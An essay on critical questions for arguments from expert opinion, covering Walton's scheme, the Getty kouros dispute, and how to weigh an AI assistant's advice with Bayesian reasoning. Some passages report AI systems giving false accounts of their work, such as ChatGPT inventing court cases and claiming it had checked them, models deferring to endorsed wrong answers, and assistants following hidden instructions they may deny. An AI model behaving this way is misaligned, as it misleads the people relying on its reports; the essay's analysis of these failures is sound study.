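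Walton originally attached no burden to asking a critical question. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, revise this view by separating two ways of asking. If a woman says she must sell her car to pay her rent, a friend might ask whether there is any other way. If he just wants to know, she can restore her argument by replying that she can't think of one and asking whether he can. If he means that there is a better way, he is making a claim and has to support it by naming an alternative.

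Walton and Godden also hold that the questioner must show that an answer is unsatisfactory, and that the person answering need not show that it is good. Without a rule like this, a stubborn critic could reject every answer. But the rule puts laypeople at a disadvantage. If the examiner answers the lawyer by citing a technical report, a juror may not know whether the report supports her, yet under the rule her argument is back in force. A confident but poor answer can therefore succeed in a dialogue, and the juror would be wrong to treat that success as proof that the samples match.

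### How Carneades divides the burden

Walton and Gordon concluded that different critical questions need different rules. Gordon and his colleagues built this idea into Carneades, a computer model of argument that represents critical questions as additional premises. The model has three types of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until someone questions it. An exception has no effect until someone produces evidence that it applies. Walton gives the following version of the expert-opinion scheme.

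| Statement | Type of premise | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| E is an expert in the field | Ordinary premise | The person relying on E |
| A belongs to the field | Ordinary premise | The person relying on E |
| E asserts A | Ordinary premise | The person relying on E |
| E has evidence for A | Assumption | The person relying on E, once someone asks |
| E is personally unreliable | Exception | The challenger |
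| A conflicts with what other experts assert | Exception | The challenger |

This gives sensible results in the trial. When the lawyer asks for the examiner's evidence, the prosecutor has to supply some or lose the argument. When the lawyer asks whether the examiner is honest, the prosecutor can say "Of course" and move on, unless the lawyer can show an undercutter, for instance that she falsified a report last year. Disagreement among experts can count as an exception, which removes the support that the examiner's word gave to the claim of a match. The other expert's testimony can also be used as a rebutter, a separate argument against the match.

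The division exists because an appeal to an expert makes little sense unless the expert has evidence, whereas anyone who accuses an expert of dishonesty should be able to back up the accusation. The challenger still needs to know how much backing is enough. Walton and Gordon compare two legal theories, using the presumption that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived. Suppose the addressee says that he checks his post every day and never got it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, any evidence against a presumption can defeat it, so his word may be enough. Under the rival theory, he has to show that the letter more likely than not did not arrive. Applied to an expert, the first theory might let one careless report defeat her testimony, while the second would require evidence that she is probably unreliable.

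A weakness of this division is that challengers often can't get the evidence they need. A patient who suspects that a drug company pays her doctor may have no way to find out except by asking him. Gordon and colleagues mention that civil courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the party with better access to the evidence, and Carneades lets its users reclassify a premise. They could reasonably treat the doctor's independence as an assumption, so that he has to disclose any payments when the patient asks.

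The questions are still useful in practice after each has been turned into a premise. A juror will remember six questions more easily than a scheme with six premises of three types. Becker, in *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, finds the theory of schemes not fully satisfactory as a theory, but easy to grasp, teach and use.

### How strong the case has to be

Carneades also uses a rule, called a proof standard, to determine when the arguments for a statement are strong enough to accept it. The audience, whoever has to be convinced, decides which premises to accept. Each argument has a weight and is applicable if its premises hold and no exception defeats it. Let P be the weight of the strongest applicable argument for the statement and C that of the strongest one against it. Walton lists four proof standards, each including the requirements of the one before.

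| Proof standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the statement |
| Preponderance of evidence | Also, P > C |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Also, P > α and P − C > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Also, C < γ |

The thresholds α, β and γ depend on the context. The last standard limits C because a very strong case for a statement can still leave reasonable doubt if the case against it is fairly strong.

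### The Getty kouros

Walton tests the method on a real dispute about a kouros, a type of ancient Greek statue showing a standing nude youth. The J. Paul Getty Museum in California bought the statue in 1985, for seven million dollars by his account. If it is genuine, it dates from about 530 BC.

Two geologists supported the statue's authenticity. Norman Herz determined with 90% probability that the marble came from the Greek island of Thasos. This was weak evidence of age, since a modern forger could also get marble from Thasos. Stanley Margolis had a much stronger argument. The statue is made of dolomite, a stone containing magnesium, and he found that magnesium had leached out of its surface. He concluded that this could only have happened over many centuries, and therefore that no forger could have made the statue.

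Margolis's argument does well on the six questions. He was a geology professor speaking about the weathering of stone, he stated his conclusion clearly, and he had physical evidence. Then, in the early 1990s, the marine chemist Miriam Kastner removed magnesium from dolomite in a laboratory, and Margolis's own results confirmed that this was possible. The finding undercut his argument much as the red light undercuts the appearance of the red object. A genuine statue could have lost its magnesium over centuries, but a forger might have produced the same loss in a workshop.

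In the Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993), the curator Marion True reports that the altered surface turned out to be calcium oxalate, which forms when dolomitic marble reacts with oxalic acid. Lichens can produce this acid, and forgers use it to clean stone. So Margolis's premise about what had happened to the surface was also in doubt. But she adds that nobody had yet managed to reproduce the statue's surface in a laboratory, so the argument that a forger would have struggled to make it still had some force.

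According to its papers, the statue had been in the collection of a Geneva doctor, Jean Lauffenburger, since the 1930s. The papers included a photocopied letter in the name of Ernst Langlotz, a leading scholar of Greek sculpture. The letter was dated 1952, but the postcode in its letterhead did not exist until 1972. When the museum asked for the original letters, it learned that they had disappeared. The opinion question covers this kind of fraud because it is about whether the expert really said what others attribute to him. A reader can check a postcode without knowing anything about sculpture.

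The forged letter removed the reason to believe in the Geneva collection. It was weaker evidence that the statue was a forgery, because a dealer selling a genuine statue from an illegal dig would also have had a motive to invent a history for it. In 1990, a scholar found a small fake kouros that resembled the Getty's and was also carved from Thasian marble. The museum bought it for study, expecting it to help prove that the larger statue was fake. Tests showed that the two came from different blocks, and only the small one had marks from power tools.

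The verdict depends on the proof standard, as an example with invented weights between 0 and 1 shows. Let α be 0.7, β be 0.3 and γ be 0.1. Suppose the weathering argument has a weight of 0.8, the argument from the marble's origin 0.3, and the argument against the statue from its false history 0.6. Then P is 0.8 and C is 0.6. The claim that the statue is genuine meets the preponderance standard but not the clear and convincing standard, because P − C is 0.2, which is less than β. If Kastner's result reduces the weight of the weathering argument to 0.4, P falls below C and the claim meets only the scintilla standard.

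These figures also show a limitation of the model. P is the weight of the single strongest argument, so the marble's origin adds nothing to the case as long as the weathering argument weighs more. Most people would think two independent arguments support a conclusion better than one. Walton agrees that the geologists' findings seem to reinforce each other and acknowledges that Carneades had no solution to this problem.

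Walton thinks that the preponderance standard might have been met, but that authenticity calls for a higher one because forgers are so skilful. He concludes that, given the statue's weak history, the evidence couldn't reasonably meet that higher standard. Asking more experts did not settle the question. Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros* reports that nineteen of them met in Athens in 1992 and failed to agree. For years the museum labelled the statue "Greek, about 530 B.C. or modern forgery". The label was fair, because there was some evidence for both possibilities but not enough for either to meet a demanding standard.

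The label is no longer on display. The museum moved the statue into storage when it rearranged its galleries in 2018, according to Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018), a blog post quoting a *Los Angeles Times* report. According to *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa*, a news article from the same month, the museum's director, Timothy Potts, said "It's fake", and visitors could see the statue by appointment. Potts's conclusion is stronger than Walton's, because failing to prove that a statue is genuine doesn't prove that it is a forgery.

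### Incomplete lists and endless questions

Before Kastner's experiment, someone could have gone through all six questions about Margolis and found nothing wrong. The list doesn't include the question that mattered, which was whether anything other than time could remove the magnesium. The backup evidence question comes close, but a person could easily ask for Margolis's evidence, see that he had some and stop there.

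Critics can also object that the questioning has no natural end. Each of the six questions has sub-questions. *A Network of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Pyon and Ri, 2022) describes how answering a critical question can bring in further schemes, which have critical questions of their own. If the medical examiner supports her opinion with a laboratory report, she is relying on the technician who wrote it, and the lawyer can ask her all six questions again about the technician.

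Walton and Godden answer that questioning stops when one side can't meet its burden of proof. A lawyer who has no evidence of dishonesty has to drop the subject, and an examiner who has no evidence of a match has to withdraw her claim. Any conclusion holds only for the information available at the time, so a new discovery can reopen the question, as Kastner's did. This works well in a court, which has rules about evidence and a judge to enforce them. A person deciding alone has nobody to rule that she has asked enough, so she needs a practical limit, such as stopping when the next check would take more time or money than it is likely to save her.

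To address the incompleteness of lists of critical questions, some theorists propose starting from the parts that any argument has. In its most general form, an argument consists of a premise, a conclusion, and the claim that if the premise is true, so is the conclusion. A critic can therefore ask whether the premise is true, whether it supports the conclusion, and whether there is some other reason to reject the conclusion. Any objection to the content of an argument should fall under at least one of these questions, so a list built this way is much more likely to be complete. The second question covers undercutters, including Kastner's result, and the third covers rebutters. Walton and Godden cite a textbook with three tests very similar to these questions.

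General questions of this kind can be asked without first identifying the scheme. This may appeal to critics such as Hernández (2023), who argues in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* that tying the questions to schemes has held back research on schemes. General questions can also show where a specific list has gaps. In the expert-opinion list, for example, only the trustworthiness and backup evidence questions deal with whether E's word supports A, and neither prompts anyone to look for another explanation of E's evidence.

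The general questions help a layperson much less, though. A juror may not know how to begin checking whether the examiner's premises support the conclusion, but she can check what the examiner actually wrote by asking to see the report. She may find that the examiner wrote only that the test could not rule the suspect out.

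## Restating the questions for an AI system

The engineer's difficulty begins with the scheme's first premise, that E is an expert. A medical examiner has studied her subject, holds opinions about the samples and signs her report. The assistant that approved the steel beam has been through something like study, but it may not hold opinions and it certainly hasn't signed a report. If no AI system can be an expert, the six questions may be the wrong ones to ask about it.

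### Whether an AI system can take the expert's place

Philosophers who think an AI system can be an epistemic authority usually argue from its reliability. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, makes a case for "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems that play much the same role as human authorities. He borrows the philosopher Jäger's definition, which is roughly that A is an authority for a person in some field if A is much better placed than she is to find the truth in that field, can and will help her do so, and she correctly recognises this. The definition is relative to the person, so an AI assistant could be an authority on steel for a florist but not for a bridge designer.

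On other accounts, an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Lange thinks it fairly obvious that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against those accounts. One of his examples is software that reads medical scans, in some cases more accurately than doctors. Such software is a stronger example than a general assistant, because it does one job and researchers can measure its error rate. Lange is more cautious about how far anyone should defer to an artificial authority.

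*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026), takes a similar approach. It defines AI systems by what they do and sets aside whether they have justified beliefs. It argues that trust should rest on properties people can verify, including demonstrable competence and openness to being proved wrong.

The case against starts from the claim, made by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), that a language model continues text according to learned probabilities and has no beliefs it could test or withdraw. They use the word "Epistemia" for plausible language taking the place of evaluation. They deny that a language model could deserve trust, whereas warnings about trusting AI too much generally assume that the source could have deserved it but didn't. They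 add that the problem remains when the answers are accurate. If an engineer installs a beam on an AI assistant's word, she has skipped the judgement that would have justified her choice, even if the beam is sound.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. Magnus similarly argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots lack authority. A chatbot has a model of what people write but no independent connection to the world they write about, so it can't be concerned with whether its sentences are true. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

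Some of this argument will become outdated, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues support their view partly with tasks that models failed, and models keep improving. The point about beliefs doesn't depend on those failures, but a source can be reliable without having beliefs. People reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs or concern for truth either. The objection about responsibility matters more to the engineer. A consultant who signs off the beam puts his name and insurance behind it, but if she relies on the assistant, she is the only person answerable for the floor.

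### Treating the answer as an instrument reading

An alternative is to treat the assistant as an instrument, like the thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sets out two conditions from the philosopher Ernest Sosa for justifiably believing something based on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some good reason to assume it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly. Critics reply that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so the first condition would rule out every clock. Iizuka answers that people don't take a clock at face value. Someone who sees 1:55:06 believes it is about five to two, and a small error doesn't undermine that belief.

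A reader can treat an AI answer in the same way. Taken at face value, the answer means that the engineer can reuse the beam. If she treats the assistant as an instrument, the answer shows only that a beam of this size passes a bending check if the steel has a strength of 275. She has good reason to accept this much smaller claim.

Iizuka also shows how a careful reader can get reliable beliefs from a source that isn't very reliable. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's statement is true. Let *b* be the probability that the reader judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Of the statements she accepts, the share that are true is

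*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%, the share is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. If *b* is 50%, which means she is only guessing, the share is 60%, the same as the AI's record.

In the model, she is equally good at spotting true and false statements, but people may not be. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the assistant Theta, people who saw bare answers accepted 67.2% of the right ones and 78.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if a source is right 60% of the time, only about 56% of the answers people accept are right, compared with 60% if they accepted everything. The Theta questions were unusually hard, so this is a harsh test, but it shows how much depends on the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which critical questions are meant to improve.

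Which of the six questions still apply depends on how we view the AI system. If reliability is enough for expertise, they all apply, except that asking about honesty makes little sense for a system without beliefs. If the system is an instrument, they become the questions a technician would ask about a gauge: how accurate it is, what range it covers, whether she is reading it correctly, whether something is interfering with it, whether a second gauge agrees and whether anyone connected it to what it is supposed to measure. If a language model can't deserve trust at all, the questions about its expertise and character no longer apply, but the engineer can still ask whether the clause exists, what human experts think and what anyone knows about this beam.

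Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as a scientist uses a model, and watching for the differences that matter to the conclusion. This lets us use the scheme without deciding what the system is. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that the categories of expert and instrument need not exclude each other, so we may not have to choose between them for an AI system. Here it seems sensible for the engineer to put the assistant in E's place and change each question wherever the assistant differs from a person.

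### What a layperson can find out about an expert

To answer any of the questions, she needs evidence she can get without becoming a specialist in old steel. Goldman lists five kinds that a novice might have when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
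- signs of interests or biases
- the experts' past track records

Most of these match one of Walton's questions. For example, agreement bears on consistency, and interests bear on trustworthiness. Information about interests is often the easiest to get, and it can be revealing. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

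Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, but a novice who can't tell whether an expert's answers are right can't count how many were. He responds that some statements take an expert to judge at one time but not at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. On the day itself, anyone there can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have some special way of knowing them.

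Similarly, only a specialist can estimate the strength of an old steel beam by looking at it, but anyone can compare the estimate with a laboratory's result. The engineer's firm could build a track record for the assistant by repeating this comparison. Checking whether floors collapse would be a much worse test, since a weak beam can stand for years if nobody loads it fully.

Arguments are harder for a novice to use. She can sometimes follow an expert's premises and see that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. Often she can't, but she may still learn something indirectly from how the experts argue. Suppose one expert has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never offers one in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but the most likely explanation for the pattern may be that the first expert knows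 more, which would make that expert more likely to be right.

Goldman regards this as a real but inconclusive sign. He gives less weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for experts who seem convincing.

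A human expert who answers a hard question at once, in good technical prose, has probably thought about it before. A language model can answer this way whether or not it is right, so mastery of the subject is no longer the best explanation for such an answer. Magnus describes how a reader might believe an account of high-energy physics partly because its writer sounds like a physicist. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that people also treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. In a mock trial, jurors judged more confident witnesses to be more credible and more expert.

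Rebuttals are a better sign than style, but models may have made them less reliable too. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, arguing for the truth gave human advisors a clear advantage and seemed to give GPT-5 a smaller one. So a person may learn less about who was right from losing an argument to GPT-5 than from losing one to another human. However, winning someone over isn't quite what Goldman meant by doing better in a dispute. The engineer also has only one assistant and no rival to compare it with. She could ask a second model to argue against the first, but each could probably produce a rebuttal to anything the other said.

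If the assistant contradicts itself or can't name any measurement of the beam, she has found a problem, even if she knows little about steel.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman and argues for giving up on the problem of how novices should choose between experts. That would be a serious problem for the engineer if she had only rival opinions to go on, but she can have a piece of the beam tested.

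### The six questions and the steel beam

The assistant put the bending stress in the beam at 180 newtons per square millimetre and the strength of its steel at 275. The engineer can ask the questions in order.

**Expertise.** A human expert's degree and licence show that other experts have examined her and found that she knows the field's basic facts and methods. Model developers publish exam scores too, but a score is a weaker guide to what a model can do than to what a person can do. A licensing exam samples what a person has learned over years of training, and examiners know from experience what people who pass it can usually do at work. The engineer should ask how often this assistant is right about beams like hers.

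Magnus argues that no single figure could answer this for a chatbot in general, because its accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question. Developers also change their systems between conversations, so a record from last year may belong to what is in effect a different system. The firm can partly address this by testing the current version on 20 old beams for which it has laboratory results. A perfect score would be encouraging but not decisive, since an assistant that is wrong in 14% of such cases would still get all 20 right about one time in 20. The set also has to include unsafe beams, because an assistant that always answered yes would get full marks if all 20 were sound.

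**Field.** Dr Bradshaw, the family doctor, was plainly outside his field when he gave opinions on nuclear fusion. An AI system can be competent at one task but not at another that a person would learn alongside it. An engineer who can calculate a bending moment almost certainly also knows when a beam will buckle sideways, because the same course teaches both. The assistant's correct arithmetic is much weaker evidence that it can deal with buckling.

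Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this unevenness in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment. It could explain how patterns changed across a grid but had trouble counting the shapes in it. Anyone would assume that a person who could explain the patterns could also count the shapes.

The engineer therefore needs results for each task her decision depends on. If buckling limited this beam to 60% of the strength of its steel, the limit would be 165, and a stress of 180 would be too high even though the bending calculation was correct.

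**Opinion.** When someone reports what an expert said, the listener should ask what the expert's words were and whether the conclusion follows from them. The assistant's words are on the screen, so the first question is easy to answer. For the second, the assistant's calculation supports only the claim that the beam passes in bending for the assumed load and steel, which is much weaker than "You can reuse it."

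When the assistant cites the standard, it is also reporting someone else's words, and it may have invented them. Magnus describes two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many assistants can now search for documents, which removes one cause of the problem, but an assistant's statement that it has checked is still just more of its output. The engineer has to open the standard and find the clause, which many people wouldn't do. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, so they would have missed an invented source.

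For a person, the **trustworthiness** question covers bias, honesty and care. For an AI system, the engineer can ask what besides facts about the beam might have made the system more likely to answer "yes".

The engineer's own message might have influenced the AI's answer. Suppose she had written, "My contractor has thirty years' experience and says this beam is fine. Can I reuse it?" *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) measured how language models respond when a question comes with an answer that someone has endorsed. The more expert the endorser, the more the models moved towards that answer. When the endorsed answer was wrong, a highly expert endorser made them switch to it more often and with more confidence. Models that reason at length before answering were about as susceptible as others. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, showed the pattern clearly on medical exam questions, of which it got about 54%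 right without any endorsement. The endorsers were people other than the user, much like the contractor in the engineer's message.

She can test for this by asking again in new conversations, once without mentioning the contractor and once saying that he has doubts. If the answer changes with his opinion, it reflects that opinion rather than the steel. An answer that stays the same rules out only this distortion. Asking the assistant to explain why the beam is safe would not test its answer, since GPT-4o could usually produce a similar explanation for Theta's wrong answers.

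Instructions that the engineer can't see may also influence the assistant. A company that offers an assistant can place its own text ahead of the user's message, and a dealer in reclaimed steel might tell the assistant to encourage reuse. This resembles the drug company paying for the study. The AI advisors in Jones and colleagues' experiments had instructions of this kind, and people who got no feedback trusted the advisors that were always wrong as much as the ones that were always right. Evidently, people can't detect such instructions from the conversation alone. The engineer can look for the company's published instructions or ask a service that has no stake in selling steel. She can also ask the assistant whether it has hidden instructions, but it may have been told to deny having them.

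**Consistency.** A juror wants to know whether a second laboratory agrees. The engineer can ask the assistant ten times and get ten slightly different explanations, all ending in "yes". This is weaker support than agreement among independent experts, because every answer relies on the same unmeasured figure of 275 for the steel's strength. If the steel is weaker than that, all ten are wrong. Goldman's comparison is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his claim.

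Giving the copies different job titles doesn't help much, because an agent called "the Radiologist" may be the same model as its colleagues with one extra line of instructions. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines teams of AI agents that play medical specialists and discuss a case. Under its instructions, auditors count an agent's reasoning as biased if the agent accepts a finding because "the Radiologist" reported it rather than because of what the X-ray shows.

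When the assistant's repeated answers differ, at least some of them must be wrong, but agreement shows the engineer only that the assistant is consistent. A model from another company is somewhat better, though it may have learned from many of the same documents. Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can add something. The expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a laboratory would by pulling a sample of the steel until it yields, or can examine the first expert's reasons critically enough that he would have noticed a mistake. A colleague who reworks the whole design could do the latter, provided he doesn't simply read the assistant's answer and accept it.

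**Backup evidence.** An examiner who has never opened the sample has no basis for her opinion. The assistant is in a similar position because the engineer gave it the beam's size and history but not the grade of the steel. It can give many reasons why the grade is probably the common modern one, but these may not be what led it to the figure, and none of them is a measurement of this beam. The engineer needs the manufacturer's certificate or a test result.

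She should also check that the cited clause supports the claim. Suppose the assistant accurately quotes a real clause, but the clause says that a builder may reuse steel *after* testing it. The citation then counts against the advice. This error is harder to catch than an invented clause, because a reader who confirms that the clause exists may stop there. Even opening a source that contradicts the answer may not be enough. When Theta was wrong, most people who had opened one of its links still got the question wrong.

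| Question | What to ask about a human expert | What to ask about an AI system | What could answer it | What only looks like an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How much does she know? | How often is this version right on such cases? | Its results on old beams, some of them unsafe | Exam scores |
| Field | Is this her subject? | Does it do well on this exact task? | Results for buckling and for old steel | Correct bending arithmetic |
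| Opinion | What did she say, and does the conclusion follow? | What does the output establish, and are its quotations real? | The text of the clause | The assistant's word that it has checked |
| Trustworthiness | Is she biased, dishonest or careless? | Did the user's wording or hidden instructions affect the answer? | New conversations with other wording; another service | A statement that it is impartial |
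| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Do sources agree that could have been wrong separately? | A laboratory test; a colleague's own calculation | Ten answers from one model |
| Backup evidence | What is her opinion based on? | What did it know about this beam, and do its sources support it? | A certificate or test result | A real source that says something else |

### When another scheme fits better

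These questions apply to claims that the engineer would accept because the assistant made them. To identify such claims, she can imagine each one without its source. The figure of 275 would then have no support. The remark about the roof would still be an argument, good or bad, and she should use the questions for that type of argument. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) makes the same point by comparing an argument from analogy with one from expert opinion, since each calls for its own questions.

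Some claims rest on the source but not on its expertise. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) lists a separate scheme, argument from position to know, in which a source is in a position to know about some subject and asserts A, so A is true. The foreman who took down the warehouse may know nothing about metallurgy, but he can say whether anyone cut extra holes in the beam, which the assistant can't do however much it knows about steel.

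Arguments from analogy and from consequences are also likely to turn up in explanations of this kind. Someone arguing from analogy concludes that what was true in one case will be true in a similar one, and the main question is whether the cases differ in some way that matters. Someone arguing from consequences recommends an action because of its good results. If the assistant wrote that reusing the beam would save £600, the engineer should ask how likely the saving is and what else would follow, including a £400 bill for testing.

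The third is argument from cause to effect. Suppose she asks about the old bolt holes, and the assistant replies that welding steel plates over them will restore the beam's strength. The reply has the form "A generally causes B, and A will happen here, so B will happen here". She could ask whether the assistant is an expert on welding, but it is quicker to ask about the cause. How reliably do welded plates restore a beam's strength? Could anything about this beam prevent that? To answer the second question, she again needs to know what the beam is made of, because some old steels crack from the heat of welding, and the repair could then leave the beam weaker than the holes did.

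## How much an AI's word should change a belief

Suppose the engineer asks the field question about her assistant and learns that it does poorly on old steel. She should now give its "yes" less weight, but she can't work out from the six questions whether that means slightly less or none at all. She can use probability theory to calculate how much weight to give it if she has rough figures for how the assistant behaves.

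### Bayes' rule for testimony

The weight of a "yes" depends on two probabilities: how likely the assistant is to say it if the beam is sound, and how likely if the beam is unsafe. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The probability that it is true equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

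Suppose the assistant approves 90% of sound beams and 30% of unsafe ones. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the engineer starts with a probability of 0.5 that her beam is sound, her odds are 1, and a "yes" raises them to 3, a probability of 0.75. If she had started at 0.8, because most beams from such warehouses are sound, the same "yes" would raise the probability to 0.92. If the beam came from a scrapyard where only one in ten is sound, it would raise the probability only to 0.25.

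Bad answers to the critical questions change the ratio. The table gives invented figures for four assistants, all with a starting probability of 0.5.

| Assistant | Says "yes" to sound beams | Says "yes" to unsafe beams | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in its field | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Outside its field | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.55 |
| Told to say "yes" half the time, whatever the facts | 95% | 65% | 1.46 | 0.59 |
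| Always says "yes" | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

The third row describes a bias that hidden instructions from a steel dealer might produce. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) treats bias in much the same way, with a source's claims depending less on the truth as its bias grows. The model also implies that a claim carries more weight when it goes against the source's bias. The assistant in the third row says "no" to 5% of sound beams and 35% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 1/7. Without the bias, the figures would be 10% and 70%, which give the same ratio. The dealer's instructions therefore make the assistant's "yes" much weaker evidence but don't change the strength of its "no".

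In these terms, a complete undercutter makes the ratio 1, while a rebutter is separate evidence with a ratio below 1.

She can't work out the ratio from an overall accuracy score. The firm's assistant that approved all 100 old beams, of which 80 were sound, was right 80% of the time, yet its "yes" had a ratio of 1 and so was no evidence that a beam was sound. To estimate the ratio, the firm has to test the assistant on sound and unsafe beams separately. If it approved 45 of 50 sound beams and 15 of 50 unsafe ones, the firm would get a rough estimate of 3. With only 50 unsafe beams, the true rate of wrong approvals could easily be between about 19% and 44%. That puts the ratio between about 2 and 4.7, and her belief between 0.67 and 0.82.

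### Strong evidence from a doubtful source

Often a source passes on evidence as well as a verdict. The assistant might write that a laboratory has tested beams from this warehouse and found them sound. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to combine the strength of the reported evidence with the reliability of whoever reports it. The probability of getting the report, if the claim is true, is

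P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable).

The same formula, with "false" in place of "true", gives the bottom half of the ratio.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the assistant is reporting a real test, that a real test would be infallible, and that otherwise the assistant is as likely to write "sound" as "unsafe". If the beams are sound, the probability that it writes "sound" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If they are unsafe, the probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ratio is 4, so the engineer's belief that the beams are sound rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Naming a better laboratory could not raise it further, because the test is already assumed to be infallible. Hahn and colleagues describe this limit as a general consequence of partial reliability. The engineer therefore learns much more by opening the source than by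 reading an impressive account of it, because once she has the certificate she no longer has to allow for the 40% chance that there was no test.

### How closely people follow the rule

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because one experiment or fifty, depending on the version, found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be, from 0 to 10. The better source and the larger number of experiments each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

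The second experiment measured what 120 university students themselves believed about an energy drink called Fizz, before and after they read an argument for it. The argument came from either the same sort of email or a consumer watchdog. The strong argument was based on laboratory tests on athletes, the middle one on quotes from a tennis player and a football team, and the weak one on the drink being orange and having bubbles. Only the middle argument was clearly more persuasive when it came from the watchdog. Even after the strong argument from the watchdog, average belief was 7.6 out of 10. This might be the levelling out that the theory predicts, or it might only reflect people's reluctance to use the ends of a scale.

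These results show that people consider both the quality of the source and the strength of the argument, and don't simply add them up. But the results are a lenient test of Bayes' rule, because the rule allows a better source to make either more or less difference as the argument gets stronger, depending on how convinced people already are. The rating scale was also too coarse to calculate each person's likelihood ratio.

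In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) made numerical predictions by turning Walton's scheme into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities linking them. In this network, the expert's expertise and trustworthiness affect what the expert says. Its predictions were "broadly consistent" with how convincing people rated a claim to be in two experiments. Young and de‐Wit describe the method, which they also used. Participants read a dialogue and estimate what one character should believe before and after hearing from the source. In *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues also report a good fit in two studies where people judged a defendant's guilt from witness testimony.

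People therefore seem to judge reasonably well how much a source's qualities should matter, at least when a story makes those qualities plain. Hahn and colleagues warn that what people think ought to convince someone can differ from what convinces them. Someone who follows the rule perfectly will also go wrong if she puts in the wrong numbers, which is the more likely problem with AI systems. For example, the participants who got no feedback on GPT-4.5's answers would have used much the same numbers whether it had been right or wrong.

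### When a second system agrees

Suppose the engineer consults a second assistant with the same rates, and it also says "yes". If the two make their errors independently, she multiplies her odds by 3 again, which brings them to 9 and her belief to 0.9. If the second assistant always repeats the first, it would say "yes" whether or not the beam is sound. Its ratio is then 1, and her belief stays at 0.75, even if she consults nine more copies.

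Most pairs of AI systems probably fall between full independence and pure copying. If the second copies the first half the time and otherwise judges for itself, the probability that it answers "yes" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 for a sound beam and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 for an unsafe one. The ratio of 1.46 raises her belief from 0.75 to 0.81, well below the 0.9 she would reach if the two systems were independent.

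An engineer who asks two AI systems whether beams are safe can test how independent the systems are without knowing how their developers trained them. She gives both systems the same 100 unsafe beams and counts how many both approve. If each system wrongly approves 30% of unsafe beams, two independent systems would both approve about 9, while a system and its copy would both approve about 30. A count near 30 means the second opinion is nearly worthless, even if the systems come from different companies.

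Disagreement from the second assistant can change her belief more than agreement would. If the second assistant is independent and says "no", the ratio for that answer is 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7, so her odds fall from 3 to 3/7 and her belief falls to 0.3. A refusal from either assistant is stronger evidence than an approval because both approve unsafe beams more often than they reject safe ones.

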